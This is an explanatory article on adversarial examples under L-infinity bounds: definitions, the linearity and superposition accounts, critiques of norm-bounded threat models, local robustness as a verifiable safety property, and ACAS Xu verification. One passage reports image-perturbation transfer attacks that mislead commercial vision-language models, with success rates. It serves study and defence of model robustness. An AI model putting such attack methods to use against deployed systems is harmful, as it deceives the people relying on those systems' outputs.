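# Adversarial examples under L-infinity perturbations: local robustness, and how repairing it differs from removing a backdoor

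## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that its meaning stays the same, yet a machine-learning model gives it a different label. In the standard case, someone changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and a classifier that labelled the original "car" may give the altered copy another label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers have since worked on finding such inputs, proving that a network has none near a given image, and repairing networks that mislabel them. A backdoor also makes a network mislabel altered inputs, but someone plants it there so that a particular pattern in the input (the trigger) produces a label of the attacker's choice. Ordinary training leaves networks vulnerable to adversarial examples without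 anyone planting them.

### Scores, labels and loss

An image enters a classifier as a list of n numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. By the convention that Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, follow, each number lies between 0 and 1. The network N turns this list x into K scores, one for each class. Write N_j(x) for the score of class j. The label is the class with the highest score:

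C_N(x) = argmax_j N_j(x)

Layers of units lie between the pixels and the scores. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights and biases.

To do that, training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual one, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities, p_j = exp(N_j(x)) / Σ_k exp(N_k(x)), and takes L(x, y) = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Suppose three classes have scores 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. Its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If a change to the image moved the scores to 1.4, 1.5 and 0, the loss would rise to 0.86 and the predicted label would switch to the second class.

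The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss changes as each weight or pixel value increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to make many small changes to them, over many images, in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Backpropagation, a standard procedure, computes both gradients efficiently.

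### The definition

Take an image x0 and a radius r. The neighbourhood B(x0, r) contains every image in which no coordinate differs from x0 by more than r, which is distance in the L-infinity norm. An adversarial example of x0 at radius r is an image x in B(x0, r), with all its pixels still between 0 and 1, such that

C_N(x) ≠ C_N(x0)

Many papers use ε for the radius r, and some use the term "adversarial sample" for an adversarial example. With r = 8/255, every intensity in an 8-bit image may change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps.

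This condition uses a small radius as a proxy for whether two images have the same meaning. Huang and colleagues include meaning explicitly through a "human decision oracle". In their definition, the person and the network agree about x0, the person gives x the same label as x0, and the network gives x a different label. Nobody can show a person every image in a neighbourhood, so in practice researchers assume that two images a very small distance apart look the same. Huang and colleagues also note that the word "adversarial" is used for historical reasons, since a mismatch between person and network need not involve an adversary.

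An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any label other than C_N(x0). A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces one label l that the attacker picked beforehand, so every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but the reverse need not hold. The distinction disappears when there are only two classes but is large when there are a thousand. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allows 10 optimisation steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones in its benchmark.

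Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can therefore compute its gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. Wang and colleagues sort black-box attacks by the information the attacker can still use. In score-based attacks, the attacker queries the network and uses its scores. In decision-based attacks, the attacker uses only the label. In transfer attacks, the attacker sends no queries while building the image, but makes an adversarial example for another network, the surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the victim. Which images in B(x0, r) are adversarial examples depends only on N, x0 and r, not on what the attacker knows.

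### The smallest perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues did not start from a radius. They took an image x and a label l of their choosing and looked for the smallest change δ that yields that label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C_N(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^n

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 norm (Euclidean length) of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The last constraint keeps every pixel in the range from black to white, so the result is a valid image. If N already gives x the label l, the solution is δ = 0, so the problem is interesting only for other labels.

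Solving it exactly is hard, so they replaced the condition on the label with a loss term. They minimised c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, l), keeping the pixels in range, and searched over the constant c for a small change that produced the label l. Here L is the loss for the wrong label l, so the attacker lowers it. This would give the true minimum if the loss were convex. Neural networks are generally not convex, so the method finds an adversarial example that may not be the nearest one. The distances they found are in effect upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

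They reported those distances as the root-mean-square change per pixel, ‖δ‖₂/√n. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units mislabelled 1.64% of the test digits, but adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of nearly twice that size, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. When noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, and random sampling around an image almost never finds the directions that cause errors.

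Photographs needed less distortion. Szegedy and colleagues altered randomly chosen, correctly classified photographs until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They wrote that for every image they tried, in every network they studied, they could produce an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. They showed the pictures as evidence of this but ran no study with human observers.

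They also fed the examples made for each MNIST network to all the others and found that many still caused errors. This surprised them more than their other finding, because the exact perturbation might have been an accident of a single training run. They called the effect cross-model generalisation, and later authors call it transfer.

Transfer varied more than the general claim suggests. Examples made for the 100-unit network raised the error rate of a similar network with 200 units per layer from zero on the undistorted digits to 6.6%, and that of a plain linear classifier from 6.7% to 28.9%. Another linear classifier, with very heavy regularisation, got 21.1% of the examples wrong, about the same as its 21.2% error rate on the undistorted digits. Transfer was much stronger when the distortion was larger. Examples made for the heavily regularised classifier, with an average distortion of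 0.14, caused error rates of 47% to 48% in the two networks with hidden layers.

A second experiment split the 60,000 training digits into halves and trained networks on each. A network trained on the second half misclassified 5.9% of test digits distorted to fool a network of identical design trained on the first half, compared with 2.4% of digits with random noise of about the same size. When both were scaled up to a distortion of 0.1, the perturbations caused 43% errors and the noise 2.7%. The two networks were therefore vulnerable to perturbations in some of the same directions, although they shared no training images, but a perturbation just big enough to fool one was usually too small to fool the other.

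### From the smallest perturbation to a fixed radius

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) set a bound ε in advance on the change to any single pixel and asked whether some perturbation within that bound changes the label. They justified the bound by arguing that it is not rational for a classifier to respond to differences smaller than the precision of its input. For example, digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything below 1/255 of the range.

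Goodfellow and colleagues thought linear arithmetic was enough to explain adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier pictured them as rare pockets in the input space, found near almost every image but hardly ever met by chance. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average absolute value m. Raising each value by ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the score by εmn. Each value changes by only ε, but the increase in the score grows with the number of values. With m = 0.1 and ε = 1/255, the score rises by 0.3 for a 784-pixel digit and by 59 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values. Networks made of ReLUs and similar units are not linear, but on this account they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

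Goodfellow and colleagues' early error rates are now of historical interest, since they come from undefended 2014 networks and a single step along the gradient. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the perturbed digits. A maxout network, a stronger design at the time, mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is clearly visible, but they defended it because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the error rate was 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but they had rescaled the images, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.

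Later work on robustness adopted the fixed radius. Wang and colleagues state the problem as finding the x in the neighbourhood of x0 that maximises the loss L(x, y), where y is the correct label. Loss is closely tied to the predicted label, but raising it does not always change the label. If cross-entropy is below log 2, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. If it is above log K, where K is the number of classes, the correct class has less than 1/K of the probability, so some other class must have more and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

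The two formulations contain much the same information. Let d be the distance from x0 to the nearest image with a different label, measured in the same norm as r. Ignoring ties between scores, x0 has an adversarial example at radius r exactly when d ≤ r. The figures from 2013 do not convert directly to L-infinity distances, because a root-mean-square change of 0.058 means that the most altered pixel moved by at least 0.058, and it may have moved much further. Fixing r gives a yes-or-no result for every test image, so a network's robustness can be reported as a percentage that two laboratories can compare. It also makes the absence of adversarial examples a claim about a definite set of inputs, which someone can try to prove or train a network to satisfy.

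### Current models

Standard image classifiers still have many adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on 1,000 photographs in the style of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, at a radius of 16/255. A basic ten-step attack with access to the weights of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, caused it to mislabel 99.6% of the photographs. The same altered images transferred poorly to seven other standard networks, which mislabelled between 7.5% and 36.5% of them. A more elaborate gradient method, GRA, did slightly worse on ResNet-50 (97.5%) but raised the range for the other seven to between 46.3% and 84.6%. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect the attack method more than the robustness of the network being tested.

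Vision-language models reply in words to an image and a written prompt, so strictly they have no label C_N(x). Researchers adapt the targeted attack by choosing a second image as the target, perturbing the original image within the radius, and counting a success when the model's description fits the target. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 pairs of images with a radius of 16/255 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They optimised the perturbations on four openly available image encoders, without access to the commercial models' internals. The attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 97% of the pairs, on GPT-6.1 Sol for 61% and on GPT-6 Astra for 60%.

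A radius of 16/255 is large, nearly ten times the average distortion in the ostrich pictures, though the radius is a maximum rather than an average. At 8/255 the attack still succeeded on the GPT-6 models in 44% to 51% of cases, but at 4/255 no attack that Zhao and colleagues tried succeeded on them more than 20% of the time. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded. Under a stricter test, which required the description to match every keyword people had assigned to the target, the success rates at 16/255 fell to 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 20% for GPT-6 Astra and 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

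*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports attacks on slightly older models at the same radius and shows more clearly how much success rates depend on the judge. Without querying the victim model, the attack succeeded on 93% of image pairs for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Allowing 121 queries per image raised these rates only to 97%, 85% and 70%. Raising the judge's similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 cut the query-assisted rates to 28%, 29% and 7%. However, the lenient threshold seems closer to human opinion. Three annotators checked 300 outputs of the no-query attack and counted 77.7% as successes, compared with 79.3% for the judge.

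Newer models have not become uniformly harder to attack. Both groups ran M-Attack, an earlier transfer method, for comparison. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, it succeeded for 96% of pairs on GPT-5 and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it succeeded for 40% on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The success rate was therefore lower on the newer OpenAI model and higher on the newer Anthropic model, but the exact size of these differences means little because the two groups used different target images and judging models.

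## Why use the L-infinity norm, and what does it leave out?

The size of a change to an image depends on how one measures it. Write δ = x − x0 for the change. Its L0 norm is the number of coordinates that differ at all, its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, and its L-infinity norm is the largest single difference, max |δ_i|. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ leaves it unchanged, but the name has stuck.)

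The L0, L2 and L-infinity measures can rank two changes in opposite orders. In a 784-pixel image of a digit, with pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white has size 1 in all three. Changing every pixel by 0.1 has size 784 in L0 and 2.8 in L2, but only 0.1 in L-infinity. An L-infinity limit therefore allows every pixel to change, as long as none changes by more than the limit.

### The box and its customary sizes

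Because each coordinate can move by up to r whatever the others do, B(x0, r) is a box with sides of length 2r. The valid pixel range clips it, leaving an attacker only the part where

max(0, x0_i − r) ≤ x_i ≤ min(1, x0_i + r)

At r = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel can move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, but a black one only between 0 and 0.1.

The L2 distance from x0 is largest at the corners of the box, where every coordinate differs from x0 by r, so the maximum is √(n·r²) = r√n. Clipping does not lower this maximum for radii up to 0.5, because every pixel can move by at least 0.5 in one direction. When the image has many pixels, a box with a small L-infinity radius can therefore contain points far from x0 in L2 distance.

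| Data set | Coordinates, n | Customary radius, r | Steps on the 0 to 255 scale | L2 distance to a corner, r√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 4 | 6.09 |

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted the last two radii for a public ranking of defended classifiers. The radii came from earlier researchers, who chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the box. The radius for MNIST is larger because its pixels are nearly black-and-white.

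An 8-bit intensity has 256 levels, from 0 to 255. With r = 8/255, an intensity at level 100 can take any of the 17 levels from 92 to 108, a shift of up to about 3% of the range in either direction. For a CIFAR-10 image with no intensities near 0 or 255, the box contains 17^3072 different 8-bit images, or about 10^3780, which is too many to check one by one.

A radius means little without the scale of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one photograph with ε = 0.007, which equals one step of an 8-bit pixel value after conversion to the network's input range. Papers that use the same scale can also differ slightly in radius. RobustBench marks several entries that used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of the ranking's 8/255.

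Croce and colleagues also rank CIFAR-10 networks under L2 changes of up to 0.5. The L2 ball of that radius includes images in which one coordinate has moved by 0.5, far outside the 8/255 L-infinity box. The corners of the box are more than three times that radius from the original image, so they lie outside the ball. Since neither set contains the other, robustness on one does not imply robustness on the other.

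### The worst case for a linear score

For a linear classifier, one can calculate exactly how much damage the box allows. Suppose there are two classes and one score, s(x) = w·x + b, and the classifier picks the first class when the score is positive. A change δ alters the score by Σ w_i δ_i. Since no δ_i is larger than r in absolute value, no term in this sum can be lower than −r|w_i|. The coordinates vary independently, so the attacker can reach all of these minimum values at once by setting δ_i = −r·sign(w_i). Ignoring clipping, the lowest score in the box is

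s(x0) − r Σ |w_i| = s(x0) − r‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm of w, is the sum of the absolute weights. An image that the classifier puts in the first class keeps its label throughout the box exactly when s(x0) > r‖w‖₁.

Suppose an image of a digit has 784 pixels, every weight is 0.02 or −0.02, the clean score is 1 and r = 0.1. Then ‖w‖₁ is 15.68, and the worst-case perturbation lowers the score by 1.568, to −0.568, which flips the label. Any radius above 0.064 is enough to flip it.

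Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1. Each pixel moves the score by 0.002 up or down, and most of these movements cancel. Their sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.002 × √784 = 0.056. To flip the label, the noise would have to lower the score by about 18 standard deviations. The noisy image is as far from the original as the worst-case image, both in L-infinity (0.1) and in L2 (2.8), and differs from it only in the signs of the changes. With weights of equal size, the worst-case change in the score is √n times the standard deviation of the change from random noise, which is 28 times for this digit and 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

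Clipping can change the result of such a calculation. If half of the pixels were already at the limit the attacker wants to push them towards, the score would fall by only 0.784 and the label would stay the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 against the signs of the weights. They also trained a deeper network on digits with random noise of ±0.25. It still mislabelled 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% when trained without the noise.

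### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues apply this calculation to deep networks in their linear account, using the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. If the account is right, one step of size r along the signs of the gradient (the fast gradient sign method) should raise the loss nearly as much as any perturbation in the box can. They used the success of this simple attack as part of their evidence.

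Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. If the loss is roughly linear, a perturbation only needs to point roughly along the gradient, so adversarial examples should fill wide regions, and networks that have learned similar weights should share them. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on other classifiers. Among the examples that also fooled a linear softmax classifier, that classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, the figure was 54.3%. They accepted that linearity did not explain all of the shared mistakes.

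Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the inference that classifiers are highly vulnerable because images have many pixels. The worst-case change in w·x grows with the number of pixels, but so does w·x itself if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so the ratio between them need not change. They trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and with the digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Causing errors on 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. These are root-mean-square changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so having 51 times as many pixels barely affected the per-pixel change needed.

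They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving an image to the boundary therefore turns its right half grey, and a person would also find the result ambiguous.

The formula above is consistent with both views. The distance to the boundary in L-infinity is |s(x0)|/‖w‖₁, which is 0.5 in the black-and-white problem and 0.064 in the worked example. An image is vulnerable when the weights have a large total magnitude but their contributions mostly cancel on that image, leaving a small score. Having many pixels makes this possible but not inevitable. Tanay and Griffin propose that real images occupy a thin region of the space of all images, and that a boundary can separate the classes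 accurately inside this region while being tilted so that it runs close to the region. Tilting the boundary in directions in which the training images hardly vary does not reduce accuracy.

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) later introduced a way to find every region that a straight line crosses, and used it to test the linear account on deep networks. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. If the linear account held literally, the two images would share a region. The gradient also changed along the line, differing from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to be robust had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, so they were more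 linear than ordinary ones, which counts against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

These results show that the gradient at x0 does not accurately describe the network throughout the box. They are still consistent with the weaker idea that many small changes add up, because an attack can work even when the gradient varies a lot, as long as enough of its signs stay the same. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) lists other studies that support the linear hypothesis, but concludes that no explanation is generally accepted.

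Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still found no consensus five years later. They propose that the adding-up happens across features inside the network rather than across pixels. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and this interference stays small, but an attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their interference pushes one target feature in the same direction. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also studies attacks in these terms.

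Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes models vulnerable to attack, using small models that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units and attacks limited by the L2 norm. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, they could test only whether robust training reduces superposition, which they inferred from how well a second network could reconstruct the internal activations. The evidence supports superposition as one cause of vulnerability, at least in small models, but does not show how much of the vulnerability of large classifiers it explains.

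### Harmless-looking changes outside the box

Many changes that preserve an image's meaning have a very large L-infinity norm. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to notice, but at a sharp edge between black and white, some pixel changes by the full range of 1. Small rotations have the same effect. A sticker on a road sign can change the pixels in a limited patch by any amount, and a backdoor trigger can also be a small, strong pattern. A proof of local robustness at 8/255 covers none of these changes.

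Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) criticised the field for this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found well over fifty papers on defences that gave the attacker a random test image and a small norm limit, usually with security as the motive. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep to undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

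This is a strong objection to using accuracy within a box as a measure of security. It is a weaker objection to using the box to study how networks generalise, which Gilmer and colleagues explicitly excluded from their criticism. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and cite work on spatial shifts, colour changes and other sets of changes that match human perception better.

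The usual box may also allow the attacker unrealistically large changes. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors recognise almost all of the images produced at 8/255 by AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks in the ranking. Detection appeared to become even easier at higher resolutions. However, AutoAttack tries only to change the label, not to evade a detector. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Carlini and Wagner broke many earlier detection methods. High detection rates against an attack that isn't adapted to the detector are therefore weak evidence that 8/255 is unrealistic.

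### Images inside the box whose meaning has changed

A box can also contain images that people would label differently from x0. If a network classifies x0 correctly and is locally robust on such a box, it must get those images wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls an image x an invariance-based adversarial example if it lies within r of a correctly classified x0 and C_N(x) = C_N(x0), but people give x a different valid label.

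To find them on MNIST, they took a digit, searched for the closest image of another class after small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the radius allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted when at least 70% agreed on a new label. At r = 0.3, this happened for 21% of the automatic examples and 26% of the handmade ones. At r = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

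They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at r = 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that radius, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof correctly established that the network's label would stay the same within that radius, but this was the wrong property for these images.

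Robust training seems to make this failure worse. On the successful automatic examples at r = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. These percentages come from only about twenty images, but the other robust networks in the comparison also did worse than the undefended one.

Reducing the radius r only partly solves the problem, because some harmless changes are larger than some changes of meaning. If r is small enough to exclude every change of meaning, the network can still mislabel harmlessly altered images outside the box, but an r large enough to include those images may also include some that need a new label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks images correctly would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, since one could use that distance to classify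 any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

For MNIST, r also has an absolute limit. At r = 0.5, every box contains the uniformly grey image, so no network can label both a 3 and a 7 correctly and be locally robust around both.

Tramèr and colleagues cite work on colour images in which a change of 16/255, four times the usual radius for that data set, made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain. They also cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual radius for CIFAR-10, reliably misled people. However, Zhao and colleagues used 16/255 as their main radius against commercial vision-language models, so one cannot assume that every image within that radius keeps its meaning.

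Much of this difficulty comes from the definition of an error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point out that researchers define an error by comparing the network's label for x with one of three labels: the network's label for x0, the true label of x0, or the true label of x. All three comparisons give the same result if the network is right about x0 and the change preserves the true label. On an invariance-based example, only the third comparison finds an error. Local robustness uses the first, which requires no human judgement about x.

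### Why researchers keep the box

The main argument for the box is its exact definition. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a defence claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5. An L2 change of 1.4 that causes an error refutes that claim. An attack measured in L-infinity may reveal a useful weakness, but it refutes the claim only if it also stays within the L2 limit. Without a stated norm and radius, a defender could dismiss any successful attack as too visible, and an attacker could always make a larger change. This precision also lets Croce and colleagues compare more than 120 evaluations on the same terms.

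Proofs depend on this precision even more. We can't get a formula from human judgement for the set of images that still look like a cat, but 2n inequalities describe the clipped box completely, with one lower and one upper limit per coordinate. Because the limits are independent, a program can find the smallest and largest value of any weighted sum of pixels by treating each pixel separately, as in the linear calculation above. The first layer of a network consists of such sums, so a proof about the whole network can start from these bounds.

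## What does it mean for a classifier to be locally robust?

A classifier is locally robust at an image x0 if it gives every image in B(x0, r) the same label as x0, which means x0 has no adversarial example within that radius. Local robustness is an example of a safety property, a requirement that rules out certain outputs for a given set of inputs.

### Safety properties

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, write a safety property as a triple (N, X, Q), where N is the network, X is a set of inputs and Q is a set of permitted outputs. The network satisfies the property when

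N(x) ∈ Q for every x in X

An output here is the whole list of scores, not just the label. A single input in X with scores outside Q, called a counterexample, violates the property. If X is infinite, passing any finite number of tests cannot prove that the property holds. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) lists the unsafe outputs instead of the permitted ones, which is equivalent because Q is then everything outside the unsafe set.

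To write local robustness in this form, let l = C_N(x0) be the label that the network gives the original image. Then

X = B(x0, r) and Q = { y : y_j < y_l for every j ≠ l }

With ten classes, Q consists of nine inequalities, one for each rival label. The counterexamples are exactly the adversarial examples of x0. Because the inequalities are strict, a tie for the top score counts as a failure. Chi and colleagues don't clip the box to the valid pixel range, so it includes points with pixel values below 0 or above 1. A proof for this larger box also covers the clipped one, but a counterexample outside the valid range is not an image anyone could submit.

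### The minimum margin

The nine inequalities reduce to one number, the margin by which the original label wins:

m(x) = N_l(x) − max_{j≠l} N_j(x)

The network is locally robust at x0 exactly when the smallest margin in the neighbourhood is positive:

min { m(x) : x in B(x0, r) } > 0

When the scores in the earlier example changed from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.4, 1.5 and 0, the margin fell from 1 to −0.1. An attacker searches the box for an image with a negative margin, while a proof of robustness has to show that the margin is above zero for every image in the box.

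For a linear classifier, the minimum follows from the earlier calculation for two classes. The difference between scores l and j is itself a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w_l − w_j, so its lowest value in the unclipped box is

N_l(x0) − N_j(x0) − r‖w_l − w_j‖₁

The minimum margin is the smallest of these values over all rival classes. An attack can make a class other than the runner-up at x0 win. Suppose one rival trails the predicted class by 1, and the absolute differences between their weights add up to 5. Another trails by 3, and its differences add up to 40. At r = 0.1, the first rival still trails by at least 0.5, but the second can lead by 1.

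Local robustness depends only on the sign of the minimum margin. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any label, so a network with a larger margin than another is not necessarily more robust.

Some definitions limit how far the scores move and ignore the label. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) distinguishes several, including standard robustness, which puts a fixed limit on the change in the output, and Lipschitz robustness, which limits it to a constant L times the change in the input. If no score moves by more than η within the box, the margin falls by at most 2η, so any image that starts with a margin above 2η keeps its label. An image can also keep its label when the scores change by more than this, for example if they all rise by 100. Limits on the output also make sense for networks that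 have no labels, such as controllers. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) applies one such limit around every training point of a drone controller.

### Properties that come from engineering requirements

The best-known safety properties for neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) checked ten properties of these networks.

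Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The lowest score marks the best action, whereas an image classifier picks the class with the highest score. Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

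Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advice when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. The input set X contains every state in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km) away, the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. The property does not restrict the angle or the heading. Q contains every list of scores in which at least one other action scores higher than "clear of conflict". This requirement is weak because "clear of conflict" need not be the best or even the second-best advice.

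Katz and colleagues tested Property 2 on the 36 networks whose previous advice was a turn, and found counterexamples in 35. These violations were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was stricter than necessary. They found a more worrying counterexample to Property 8, which allows only "clear of conflict" or a repeated "weak left" in one region. It confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. Properties 3 and 4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, held on all 42 networks tested.

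The input sets in these properties come from what the aircraft must do, so an engineer can write down both X and Q before anyone trains a network. Nobody can do this for photographs, so local robustness starts from a sample image x0. X is a box around x0, and Q requires the network to give every image in X the label it gives x0. The property therefore covers only a small region around one sample, and modifying the network can change Q, because it can change the label of x0.

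Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrary points and five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. The network was robust at three of the points even at the largest radius. At the other two, it stopped being robust between 0.025 and 0.05. The same network can therefore be robust at a given radius around one point but not around another, and Katz and colleagues expected users to set an acceptable radius for each point.

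### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Write c(x) for the true label. Diochnos and colleagues give the three definitions of an error described earlier the following names, and local robustness uses prediction change:

- Prediction change: C_N(x) ≠ C_N(x0)
- Corrupted instance: C_N(x) ≠ c(x0)
- Error region: C_N(x) ≠ c(x)

An example with a single number as input shows how they differ. Suppose the true label is 1 from 0.5 upwards and 0 below, but the classifier outputs 1 only from 0.6 upwards. With x0 = 0.55 and r = 0.1, the neighbourhood runs from 0.45 to 0.65. The classifier is wrong about x0 itself, since it outputs 0 and the true label is 1.

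| x | Classifier's label | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | no |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.62 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | no |

At 0.62, the classifier is right, but the input counts as an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition because the answer differs from the wrong one at x0. At 0.46, the classifier is also right, but the input counts as adversarial under the corrupted-instance definition because the answer differs from the true label of x0. Only the error-region definition covers exactly the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which here run from 0.5 up to 0.6.

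Now suppose the classifier were perfect and switched labels at 0.5. Moving from 0.55 to 0.46 would change both the predicted label and the true one. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, 0.46 would count as an adversarial example, although the classifier never makes a mistake. Diochnos and colleagues use this case to argue for the error-region definition, under which a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples at any radius.

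They also show that the definitions can give very different measurements. Inputs are strings of random bits, an attacker flips bits, and robustness is the average number of flips an attack needs. Suppose the true answer is "yes" when two particular bits are both 1, but the classifier outputs "yes" only when twenty particular bits are all 1. By their formula for prediction change, the classifier's robustness is 20/2 + 2⁻²⁰, or about ten flips. Under the error-region definition, it is at most three. The classifier almost always outputs "no", and changing that output usually takes many flips, but setting the two bits that determine the true answer to 1 usually makes "no" wrong.

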